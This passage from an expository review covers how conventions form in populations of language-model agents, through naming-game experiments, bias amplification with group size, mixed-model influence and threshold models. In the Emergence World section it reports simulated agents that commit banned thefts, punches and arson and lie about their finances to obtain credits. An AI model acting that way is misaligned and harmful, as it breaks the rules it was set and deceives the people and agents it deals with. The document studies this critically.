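| Both played M twice | 99.9% | Both played Q twice | 98.9% |

M does better in every row, but nearly four fifths of the tilt toward M comes from the top row. The agents in that row have mismatched twice and seen a partner play each letter once, so their experience gives them little basis for choosing. They usually switch to M if their last partner played it, but if their last partner played Q, they more often stay with M than switch.

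A test of first choices cannot detect the model's habit of breaking ties towards M, because an agent with an empty memory has no mixed history to respond to. Once this habit has made M slightly more common, agents that play M match their partners more often and so keep playing it. M's lead then grows much as a lead does in the minimal naming game. The measurements pinpoint the bias for one model and one pair of letters, but do not explain why the model has it.

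The bias also affects how long a convention lasts. When the team started Llama 3.1 groups with every agent using the less favoured letter, the groups drifted to the other letter with nobody pushing them. Their initial consensus was not robust even to the ordinary randomness in the agents' choices.

### Did the models already know the game?

Researchers have published papers on naming games since 1995, and language models' training data probably includes those papers. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may simply be reproducing published results. Data leakage means that a model's training data included the test material.

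Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the experiment and asked each of them, ten times, whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating whatever had just worked. Many also predicted that everyone would converge, though less reliably. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the results can't be used to tell whether the agents are organising themselves or reproducing what they have read in their training data. Their abstract of May 2025 goes further and claims that this leakage from training data explains the results better. They also object that the experiment's code makes agents drop other options after a match, which would make agreement almost automatic.

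Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends dropping the other options as a standard part of the naming game. For its main argument, about what the models had recognised, the team repeated the quiz with a new question: whether the agent was playing against one player or a whole population. Every model answered "one player" every time, whereas most of the naming-game literature is about populations.

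The models' advice would also fail in a population. If every pair stuck to the first letter it matched on, some pairs would stick to Q and others to M, and the group would never agree. To reach agreement, agents must give up a letter that has worked for them when they meet others who use a different one. Ashery and colleagues add that a memorised script could not explain why different models favour different letters, why Llama 3.1 groups abandon an established letter, or why a stubborn minority can overturn one.

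The two sides are partly explaining different things. Barrie and Törnberg have shown that the models may well have learned to repeat what works from training text about games. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how people, or agents with no prior knowledge of coordination, would behave. But knowing where the habit came from does not tell us what 24 agents with that habit will do together. In the minimal naming game, a programmer gives the agents their rule, and their agreement still emerges from their interactions. Collective bias is the result that leakage explains least well, and Barrie and Törnberg hardly discuss it.

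The objection still stands, because a model that identifies the game as a two-player one has recognised it. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on an entirely new game, or looking inside the models for signs of recall, though they doubt either would be easy. They also note that studies of people have the same problem. In one study, economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

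### Larger groups are more predictable

Running thousands of live agents is expensive, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues simulated them from tables of probabilities in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026). An agent with two words to choose from and a memory of five games can be in only 1,365 memory states. The team recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word in every state, then ran the game from these tables without calling the models again. In checks, the simulated agents behaved very similarly to the live models.

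They tried 11 pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, in groups of 24 copies, and found that interaction could do three things to a preference:

- It could amplify one. Agents based on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settled on it more often still.
- It could create one. Agents with no first preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
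- It could reverse one. Llama 3.1 agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups more often settled on "gay".

Which convention a group settled on depended on the model. When agents chose between "her" and "his", groups of copies of one model settled on "her" for two of the models and "his" for the other two, although single agents of all four models had almost the same initial preferences.

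Larger groups settled on the favoured word more often, until they did so every time. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent over four increasing group sizes. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for the Qwen model with "Black" and "White".

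A rough calculation with the earlier Q and M figures shows why group size matters. Suppose each agent's third choice is M with probability 56.3 per cent, independently of the others. In a group of 24, M is then ahead only about 66 per cent of the time, because random variation often cancels or outweighs the bias toward M. In a group of 1,000, M is almost always ahead. Random variation averages out as the group grows, but the bias does not, because the agents are all copies and share it.

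Group size affects whether the outcome reverses the agents' first preferences. In a very small group, an early lead can decide the outcome within a few rounds, so the result mostly follows first preferences. In a larger group, no early lead is decisive, and the agents' responses to mixed memories have time to change the outcome. Llama 3.1's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, says in its summary of the paper that two groups of the same model, doing the same task, can reach opposite outcomes only because one is bigger.

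In an infinitely large group, chance disappears altogether. If x_k is the share of agents in memory state k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the double sum counts those arriving. Full agreement on either word usually makes both sides balance, so the group could in principle stay there. What matters is whether it would return after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and words, one of two things holds. Either agreement on the less favoured word is unstable, so that any small departure from it grows, or both agreements are stable but a group that starts with empty memories heads for the favoured one. Large Llama 3.1 groups were an exception with two pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", where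 both words stayed in use.

These results cover only two-word games, and the prompts made the models answer before giving any reasons. A model that reasons first could have quite different tables. But the argument about averaging out does not depend on those details, because it applies to any group whose members are all biased in the same direction.

### When every agent sees everyone's choice

A large group can also become less likely to agree. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), each agent starts with one of two meaningless options at random. One agent at a time then sees a list of what all the others currently hold and chooses again. The agents have no memory and get no reward for matching, so this is not strictly a coordination game, and agreement would not be a convention by Lewis's definition.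 It might be one by Millikan's, since the agents copy what others do.

The researchers measured how an agent's choice depends on the lead of one option over the other. If m is the lead of option A as a share of the group, so that 30 against 20 gives m = 0.2, the probability that an agent picks A is close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The formula fits nine of the ten models they tried, with a different β for each. They call β the majority force. With β at 0.5, an agent facing a 30 to 20 split picks A 55 per cent of the time, and if everyone chose again at that rate, A's lead would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 10. With β at 3, the agent picks A 77 per cent of the time and the lead would grow to about 54 points. The dividing line is β = 1. Below it, small leads fade and the group stays divided.

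Full agreement requires a higher β. With β at 1.5, only about 93 per cent of a large group is on the same side at any time, because agents keep straying from the majority. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent strays with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N contains fewer than one stray on average only if β is above half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

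For most of the models, β also fell as the list of opinions got longer. A model's critical size is the group size at which its falling β meets the rising minimum needed for agreement. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the size of informal human groups, which have 150 to 300 members. They also find that models that score higher on a general knowledge test tend to have higher limits. The comparison with people is loose because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, human groups hold together through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents only read a list of choices. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient",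 not an ability to cooperate on complex tasks.

Later work suggests that the size limit is not general. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and attributed the limit to perception. Models followed a clear majority in a list of any length, but had more trouble detecting a narrow one as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had found no such problem when they asked models only to count, so the difficulty may lie in how models use a long list when choosing, rather than in reading it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three newer models, including GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. Their majority force stayed level or rose slightly as the groups grew. If that holds more widely, the old limits apply mainly to models from 2024.

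### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In most working systems of agents, each agent interacts with some agents more than others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight fixed networks in which every agent had three neighbours. In four of the networks, short chains of neighbours connected any two agents. The other four had tighter clusters or bottlenecks between their parts. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten games. The experiment had 432 runs of 1,600 games each.

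| | Open, memory of 2 | Open, memory of 10 | Clustered, memory of 2 | Clustered, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches at the end | 99.6% | 85.2% | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Games until the group settled | 419 | 615 | 926 | 190 |

A group counts as "settled" here once the number of letters in use stops falling, even if several remain. The clustered networks kept more letters in use regardless of memory length, much as people on Centola and Baronchelli's rings kept local names. Long memories made the clustered groups settle quickly, but with several letters still in use.

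Longer memory hurt coordination in the open networks. Suppose an agent's last ten partners played M seven times and then P three times. An agent that remembers all ten games will still play M, while one that remembers only the last two will have switched to P. Agents that linked separate parts of a network matched their partners least often because their neighbours disagreed with each other, and long memories made this worse.

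The rule that best fit the agents' choices in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's study was to expect the next partner to play what past partners had played, and to choose the best reply. This is close to the rule in Young's 1993 model of adaptive play. When the researchers showed 240 of the same histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, each made the same choice as Gemini about 95 per cent of the time. All ten letters stayed available in every game, whatever had worked before, and the open groups with short memories still came close to complete agreement. Agents therefore do not need code that deletes losing options in order to agree.

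To reach agreement, copies of one model need some record of what others have done. In Saab and Abdallah (2026), *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, groups of ten copies played with randomly changing partners for 200 rounds. None of the 45 runs without memory ended in agreement. De Marzo's agents could agree without memory only because each prompt listed everyone's current choice.

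With a memory of three or ten games, all five models in Saab and Abdallah's test reached full agreement at some point in every run, but some did not keep it. Copies of the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters agreed at the end of all 18 runs, as did copies of the 32-billion version. Copies of the 14-billion version did so in only 6 of 18, and in only one of the nine runs with the longer memory. Bigger models are therefore not always better at keeping agreement, which counts against explaining De Marzo's trend by ability alone. An experiment that stops when the group first reaches consensus can also overstate how robust that consensus is.

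### Names outside the laboratory game

All these agents had a single task, which was to choose from a short list of options. Agents with other work to do sometimes develop shared expressions too. In Emergence World, an experiment that followed eight small groups of agents for days or weeks, one group came to call independent reviewers "cold hands". Baronchelli cautions in his essay on shared vocabularies that each world ran only once. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation also developed working conventions on a shared message board, including ways to identify themselves and share files.

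Such examples are easy to notice because the names caught on. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) also includes counts of names that did not catch on. The researchers followed newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared.

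Names spread mostly among agents that were near the one that coined them and had been exposed to them. In the towns and on the social network, short names did better. The names that crossed a whole town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals, which several agents would need to mention to each other. That fits the idea that conventions arise only where agents have a coordination problem to solve. In the naming game, every meeting presents the same problem and rewards agents for solving it, whereas an agent in a town can often describe a thing without needing a shared name for it. However, the evidence from the messages is correlational, and agents that see a name more often may also have more use for it.

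In follow-up experiments, Price and colleagues had agents refer to objects with no distinguishing features. The agents introduced labels, and separate populations settled on different ones. This is some evidence that models don't merely recall a convention from their training, since a recalled label should tend to be the same across populations.

Shared patterns can also arise when agents gain nothing by matching. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a wiki. The agents built these names from only 256 different pieces, such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. Older names had much less influence. A model in which each newcomer copies most pieces from recent names and occasionally invents one reproduces this pattern. The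 same model describes how first names come in and out of fashion among people. The usernames looked alike at any given time, but the popular pieces kept changing because the agents had no reason to keep any particular one.

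## Who sets the convention when agents differ

The agents in the models and experiments so far had the same tastes and learned in the same way. Agents that differ in these respects can still agree on a convention, but it may suit only some of them. They may also split into camps that cannot coordinate with each other.

### Two groups that want different things

Suppose 100 people in an office choose between two messaging apps, Ping and Chirp. Sixty prefer Ping and 40 prefer Chirp. Everyone needs to reach everyone else, and two people can do so only if they use the same app. For each person, a match is worth 2 points on the app they prefer and 1 point on the other, and a mismatch is worth nothing.

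This is an example of what Neary (2012) calls the Language Game in *Competing conventions*. Each agent plays a coordination game with everyone else. The agents belong to two groups, and those within a group are identical, but the groups rank the two conventions differently. The table gives the total payoff for each person in the office.

| | Each Ping fan gets | Each Chirp fan gets |
|---|---|---|
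| Everyone uses Ping | 198 | 99 |
| Everyone uses Chirp | 99 | 198 |
| Each group uses its own favourite | 118 | 78 |

All three outcomes are equilibria. In the split office, a Chirp fan who moved to Ping alone would reach 60 people instead of 39, but their payoff would fall from 78 to 60. So nobody moves, although both groups would do better if everyone used Ping. Of the 4,950 pairs in the office, 2,400 cannot reach each other.

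The split depends on how strongly the smaller group prefers Chirp. If each match on Chirp is worth v to a Chirp fan, staying with Chirp is worth 39v and switching to Ping is worth 60, so the split holds only when v is above about 1.54. Neary states in general form that the split is an equilibrium if the smaller group's preferences are strong enough. Strong preferences don't necessarily help the group that has them. Until v reaches about 2.54, Chirp fans would be better off in an office that used only Ping than in the split one.

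Neary also shows that group size, strength of preference and speed of adaptation all affect the long-run outcome, though none of them matters in the standard models with identical agents. Becoming relatively larger or quicker to adapt never hurts a group, and a smaller group can set the convention if it reacts faster. Suppose each group in the office is split evenly between the two apps. If the Ping fans reconsider first, they all choose Ping, which then has 80 users, and the Chirp fans follow. If the Chirp fans reconsider first, Chirp has 70 users and the Ping fans follow.

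People could avoid the conflict if they knew whom they were dealing with. In *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition* (Rozzi, 2021), players can pay to learn which group their partner belongs to before choosing. Chirp fans could then use Chirp among themselves and Ping with everyone else. Compared with an office that uses only Ping, each Chirp fan would gain 39 points across 99 contacts, so checking is worthwhile for them if it costs less than about 0.39 points per contact. The office would then have to do some checking because of its different tastes, but no messages would fail. Rozzi finds that the long-run outcome depends on the cost of checking, group size and the strength of preferences.

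The office example also rests on the assumption that everyone deals with everyone else. If most of a Chirp fan's contacts were other Chirp fans, a much weaker preference would be enough to keep that fan on Chirp. *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models* (Neary and Newton, 2017) studies which networks allow different preferences to lead to different behaviour.

Agents can give up their favourite without working out any of these payoffs. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) trained programs with different built-in preferences. The programs learned by repeating whatever had earned rewards, without a model of what other agents would do. They still formed conventions and switched between them, and some worked against their own preferred outcome when coordination required it.

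### Agents that choose by different rules

Agents who want the same thing may still decide differently. In the stag hunt, hunters who choose a best reply and make occasional mistakes end up hunting hare most of the time. What happens if some err at random and others err less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more?

*Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules* (Newton, 2021) answers this for a broad class of rules. The result relies on a property called asymmetry, which roughly means that a rule leans towards one option when the evidence for the two is swapped. Suppose a hunter expects to meet each of ten others equally often. Hare is the better choice if seven of them hunt stag and three hunt hare, and it is still the better choice if those numbers are reversed. The hunter can switch to hare without a mistake when seven others hunt stag, but can switch to stag only by mistake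 when seven hunt hare, so the rule is asymmetric towards hare.

Marcin Peski had earlier proved that if the whole process of choice leans towards an option in this sense, the convention in which everyone uses that option is stochastically stable, as hare is in the stag hunt. Newton proves that the population leans towards hare if every agent's rule does, so it is enough to check the agents one at a time. This holds when different agents follow different rules, when one agent alternates between rules, and when agents update together or separately. The working paper, *Conventions under Heterogeneous Choice Rules* (Newton, 2019), compares the rules to Lego bricks because rules that each pass the test can be combined freely.

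So diversity in decision rules need not change the long-run convention, as long as the rules all lean the same way. Best-replying hunters lean towards hare, while hunters who copy the highest earner can end up with stag, so the theorem does not settle what a population containing both would do. It also does not cover Neary's office, where the two groups lean in opposite directions. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* combines best replies with a form of imitation and finds that the mixture can produce outcomes that nobody could predict by studying either rule alone.

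Agents also differ in their position in a network, which can prevent agreement. Simulated agents that learn from repeated meetings with random neighbours always form a convention on rings, on random networks and where everyone can meet everyone. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have most of the links, they can form separate local conventions that last. For example, two linked hubs might each have 20 followers who are linked only to their own hub. If the two groups use different words, each hub hears its own group's word from 20 neighbours and the other word from one, so neither the hubs nor their followers have a reason to change.

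In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) placed learning agents on a grid and made them more likely to interact with those nearby. To the researchers' surprise, the agents learned faster when their interaction range was limited.

### A lottery among equals

Language models differ in how they respond to messages from other agents, which can give one model more influence than another even if neither is biased towards an option. To measure that influence, researchers need to know what would happen if all agents responded alike. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) provides this baseline with a model called Quantized Simplex Gossip.

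Each agent has a probability of saying each of K labels. At each step, a random speaker says one label, chosen according to its probabilities, and a random listener shifts towards it:

new x = (1 − α)x + αy

Here x is the listener's list of probabilities, y is a list with 1 for the label it heard and 0 for the others, and α is how far one message moves x. With two equally likely labels and α at 0.2, hearing "bola" once raises a listener's probability of saying "bola" from 50 to 60 per cent. The next agent to listen to it is therefore more likely to hear "bola".

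No agent preferred the word or gained by matching. The group moved away from an even split only because a speaker has to say one label or the other. If speakers could send their full list of probabilities, agents that all started at 50 per cent would stay there. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, by analogy with how chance alone can make a gene more common.

Tanaka tracks how far a group has moved towards agreement with a quantity called polarisation:

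U = Σ_k x̄_k²

where x̄_k is the average probability of label k across the group. U is 1/K when all labels are equally likely and 1 when everyone always says the same one. One message changes the group average by α/N times the difference between y and the listener's x, where N is the number of agents. Starting from an even split, squaring that change gives an increase in U of

(α²/N²)(1 − 1/K)

whichever label the speaker happened to say. Because of the N² in this formula, a group twice as large should need about four times as many messages to agree. Groups of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents came close to this prediction.

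If listeners copy completely, with α equal to 1, each label's chance of winning equals its average probability at the start. If three labels each start with a third of the group, each should therefore win a third of the time.

A small bias can load the lottery. Suppose speakers tilt slightly towards one of two labels, multiplying the odds of saying it by e^h. The probability that this label wins is then about

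1/(1 + e^(−Nh/α))

With h at 0.01 and α at 0.2, the favoured label wins 60 per cent of the time in a group of eight, 77 per cent in a group of 24, and practically always in a group of 800. When Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, but groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". Flint's team found the same effect of group size with socially loaded words. Because of this effect, Tanaka warns against treating agreement among language models as evidence that they reached it by reasoning.

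### Which model's label wins?

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of this set-up by mixing models. Each group of 24 agents had eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The researchers gave each model its own meaningless five-letter label, such as "fmhja", and filled all 20 slots of each agent's memory with its model's label. The group therefore began evenly split among the three labels.

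At each step, a randomly chosen speaker looked at its memory and said one of the three labels. A randomly chosen listener added that label to its memory and dropped the oldest entry. The prompt described repeated interactions in which players choose a label for the same thing. It offered no reward and did not ask the agents to agree, so the result is a convention only in a loose sense, as in De Marzo's experiment.

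The researchers ran 108 trials in each of seven families: GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba, Gemini and Gemma 4 from Google, and Claude 5 from Anthropic. In all seven, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's and then the weakest model's. Gemma 4's largest model won 78 per cent of its trials, compared with the 33 per cent expected if each model had an equal chance.

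The same thing happened with two models and two labels. In groups with 12 agents of each model and a memory of six labels, Opus 5 beat Haiku 4.5 in 39 of 48 trials, and the larger Qwen 3.5 model beat a smaller one in 40 of 48. The GPT-5 and Gemma 4 results were closer, at 32 of 48 each. A longer memory helped the larger model in the three open-weight families. For Qwen 2.5, the larger model's share of wins rose from 56 to 92 per cent as memory grew from six labels to 40. A longer memory did not help GPT-5 in the same way.

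The trials within open-weight families cannot separate size from ability, because the strongest model in each family is also the largest and scores best on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Minegishi and colleagues also mixed three models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of the trials, Qwen 2.5 32B 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B 25%. They conclude that no model clearly dominates when sizes are close.

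That comparison also suggests that general ability doesn't explain which model wins. Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69 per cent on the knowledge test and Gemma 4 31B scores 85, yet they won almost equally often. Qwen 2.5 also did at least as well as the much newer Qwen 3.5 model. So an organisation that mixes models from several companies can't assume that the one with the best test scores will set the group's conventions.

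### From equal to unequal pull

Minegishi and colleagues explain the results by giving each model an assertion strength, w. It measures how much an agent favours the most common label in its memory. If m_k is the share of its memory that label k takes up, the agent says k with probability

x_k = m_k[1 + w(m_k − Σ_l m_l²)]

When w is 0, an agent says each label in proportion to its share of the agent's memory. When w is 1 and there are two labels, the agent behaves as if it drew three memories at random and said whichever label came up more often. The researchers estimated w from what the agents said during the trials. For Gemma 4, they got 3.44 for the 31B model, 3.19 for the 26B model and 2.52 for E4B, the smallest. When one label makes up 60 per cent of an agent's memory, an agent using the smallest model says that label 72 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for one using the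 largest.

To go from one agent to the group, they start from Tanaka's polarisation. If every agent has the same strength w, a group that moves towards agreement can be pictured as a ball rolling downhill on a surface with height, or "energy", −wU/2. Each label has a valley where everyone says it. The valleys are equally deep, so chance decides which one the group ends up in. Minegishi and colleagues then give each label the strength of the model that started with it:

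E = −½ Σ_k w_k x̄_k²

The valley for label k now has depth w_k/2. For Gemma 4, the depths are 1.72, 1.59 and 1.26, so the largest model's label has the deepest valley.

The downhill slope in the direction of label k is w_k x̄_k. The shares must always add up to one, so a label can grow only if its slope is steeper than the average, which gives

dx̄_k/dτ = x̄_k(w_k x̄_k − Σ_l w_l x̄_l²)

where one unit of τ is the time an average agent takes to replace its whole memory, or 20 rounds here. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how fitter types spread. In this case a label's "fitness" is its current share multiplied by its model's strength.

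When the three labels are equally common, the equation reduces to (w_k − w̄)/9, where w̄ is the average of the three strengths. If the strengths are equal, every label's rate is zero and only chance can break the tie. The Gemma 4 strengths average 3.05, so the largest model's label starts to grow at 4.3 percentage points per unit of τ and the medium model's at 1.6, while the smallest model's shrinks at 5.9. Any lead then grows, because a label's fitness rises with its share. If the equation alone determined the outcome, the largest model's label would win every trial from an even start, but each message is a random draw, so the other models won 22 per cent of the time.

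### How far to trust the energy account

The estimated strengths ranked the models in the same order as their wins in all nine within-family comparisons among the open-weight models. The equation's predictions of the group's movement in a single round also correlated with the actual movement, at 0.65 for Gemma 4. But Minegishi and colleagues estimated the strengths from the same trials they used to test the account, so these results show that the account is consistent with the data, but they don't show that it can predict a new group. The method could not distinguish the large models from the medium ones among those available only through a company's service.

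The formula for a single agent can't be exactly right either, because it gives a probability of 113 per cent for an agent with w = 3.44 and a memory that is 80 per cent one label. It is better read as a rough description of agents with fairly mixed memories.

A more serious problem is that the energy always weights a label by the strength of the model that introduced it. That makes sense at the start, when only the large model's agents use its label. But if the small model's label spreads, the large model's agents start using it too, and they amplify it as strongly as they would their own. Small models won 7 to 9 per cent of trials in the open-weight families. In those trials the energy fell in only 42 to 72 per cent of rounds, although under the account it should generally fall. The researchers tried a version in which each agent's strength applies to the label it is currently using. This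 version fits these trials better, but it makes all the valleys equally deep, so it no longer predicts a winner.

This suggests the strong model's advantage comes mostly from the opening rounds. Its agents keep repeating their own label even as their memories fill with other labels, whereas a weaker model's agents waver sooner. Once one label is well ahead, every agent reinforces it. Minegishi and colleagues think larger models repeat the majority label more consistently because they are better at picking up patterns from the text they are given, but the researchers did not test this directly.

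Models may also differ as listeners. In Minegishi's experiment, the program added every label to the listener's memory, so no model could reject one. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), the listener's answer decided whether a naming game succeeded. At the most random output setting tested, Phi-3 failed to accept 70 per cent of the words it already knew. Llama 3.1 made the opposite mistake, dropping its whole vocabulary for an unknown word about half the time in the early rounds. Mistral made few errors of either kind. These are small, older models, and all the agents in each group used the same one. In a mixed group, though, a model that drops its words easily would presumably have less influence than one that keeps them.

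Mixing models did little to prevent agreement in Minegishi's game. All but one of the 324 main trials with open-weight models ended with a single label, but mixing changed which model's label the group adopted. A group of three different models can therefore end up with the habits of one, including any bad ones. This is a reason to doubt that a mixed population will be safer because its members differ.

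### A mixed town

Agents in a working system do much more than repeat labels. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could move around, talk, trade, write, vote on proposals and use more than 120 tools. They had to obtain resources to survive. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

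Akkil and colleagues compared five towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The table gives each model's survivors in its own town and the share of its actions that were punches, thefts or arson.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations in its own town | Violations in the mixed town |
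|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Three of the ten agents survived in the mixed town. If each agent had fared as its model did in its own town, the three Gemini and two Claude agents would have survived. The mixed town therefore had two fewer survivors than expected, though a difference this small in one run is weak evidence.

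Akkil and colleagues call the changes in violation rates "normative drift". They argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, so testing a model alone cannot show how safe it will be among others. Grok's rate fell about tenfold, which they attribute to restraint by a "low-violation majority". Claude's rose from zero, which they take as a sign that other agents can also increase a model's violations.

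Grok's large fall has other possible explanations. The Grok town collapsed within four days, so its rate comes from a short and violent period, while the mixed town ran for 15 days. In a town full of Grok agents, one attack could also provoke another. Three Grok agents among ten would have fewer such fights even if their inclinations had not changed. Akkil and colleagues also describe the mixed town as having a "high-violation majority" when they discuss how its Claude agents kept up their research, which makes it unclear what the town's norms were and hard to attribute Grok's improvement to them.

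The rise in Claude's violation rate comes from three violations in 8,168 actions, all by an agent called Kade. The other Claude agent committed none. A single quarrel could explain the whole rise, so it is weak evidence that Claude behaves worse around badly behaved agents.

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, or 91 per cent. The third Gemini agent committed only three. Grok's violations were just as uneven, with one agent responsible for nine out of ten. The model clearly matters, since the violation rate in Kade's role was 0.07 per cent with Claude and 3.6 per cent in the Grok town. But agents built on the same model can behave very differently, and an average over two or three of them may mostly reflect the behaviour of one agent.

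Looking only at violence and theft also misses some of the harm. The Claude town had neither, but Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims about their finances against the records and found at least 18 lies, the most of any town. Typically, an agent begged for credits and said it had none when it still had some. In the mixed town, the researchers confirmed 12 deceptions, ten by Gemini agents and none by Claude agents. Living with other models may have made Claude agents more honest, even if it also made them slightly more violent, but the counts are small and the search for lies was incomplete.

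The agents in the mixed town also found it harder to agree on what to do. They voted more than those in any other town, but only around 55 per cent of their votes were in favour, compared with 98 per cent in the Claude town. This shows that copies of one model had much less to settle, but near-unanimity is not necessarily better, since it can mean that nobody is checking the proposals.

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but their figures come from one representative run per town. They present the results as illustrations and do not claim to prove what caused the differences. Mixing the models simultaneously changed each agent's neighbours, the number of agents per model, and which models filled which roles. A much better test of whether neighbours change an agent's behaviour would be to replace one Claude agent with a Grok agent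 in an otherwise unchanged Claude town, and to repeat this many times in different roles.

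## How many dissenters overturn a convention

In Minegishi's game, even the most assertive agents could give up their label after hearing another often enough. The members of a committed minority never give theirs up, and if there are enough of them, everyone else eventually switches. The critical mass is the smallest share of the group that can make this happen. Researchers have found values from one agent in 10,000 to nearly the whole group, depending on how the other agents respond, how much they differ from one another and where the dissenters are.

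### A riot that stops at one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with exactly one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

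If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Leaving a convention works the same way if each person will leave only after enough others have.

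If F(x) is the share of people with thresholds of x or less, and r(t) is the share rioting at step t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The table uses his formula to show what happens as the spread widens. The last column adds people who riot whatever the others do, and gives the number needed to set off a mass riot.

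| Spread of thresholds (standard deviation) | Rioters out of 100 with no outside help | Extra dissenters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 13 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 | 96 | 0 |
| 100 | 66 | 0 |

For a given average threshold, a crowd is hardest to set off when everyone has the same threshold. This holds in comparison with other spreads of thresholds as well as bell curves. If the average threshold in a crowd of 100 is 25 and nobody's is above 100, then 25 dissenters are always enough. Suppose they won over k people and then stalled. The other 100 − k people would all have thresholds above 25 + k. For any k up to 75, that would put the crowd's average above 25, which contradicts the assumption. For any larger k, the dissenters and the people they had won over would number more than 100, enough to meet anyone's threshold. Spreading thresholds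 around the same average can therefore lower the number of dissenters needed but never raise it.

Differences can still block change if there is a gap in the thresholds, as in Granovetter's second crowd, or if some people have thresholds that no crowd can reach. Those holdouts are why only 66 people riot in the last row of the table.

Gaps are common in small groups. Granovetter considers a city in which thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 per cent of the crowds have nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 per cent have one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1. So more than half of the crowds have at most one rioter, although they come from a population in which everyone would riot.

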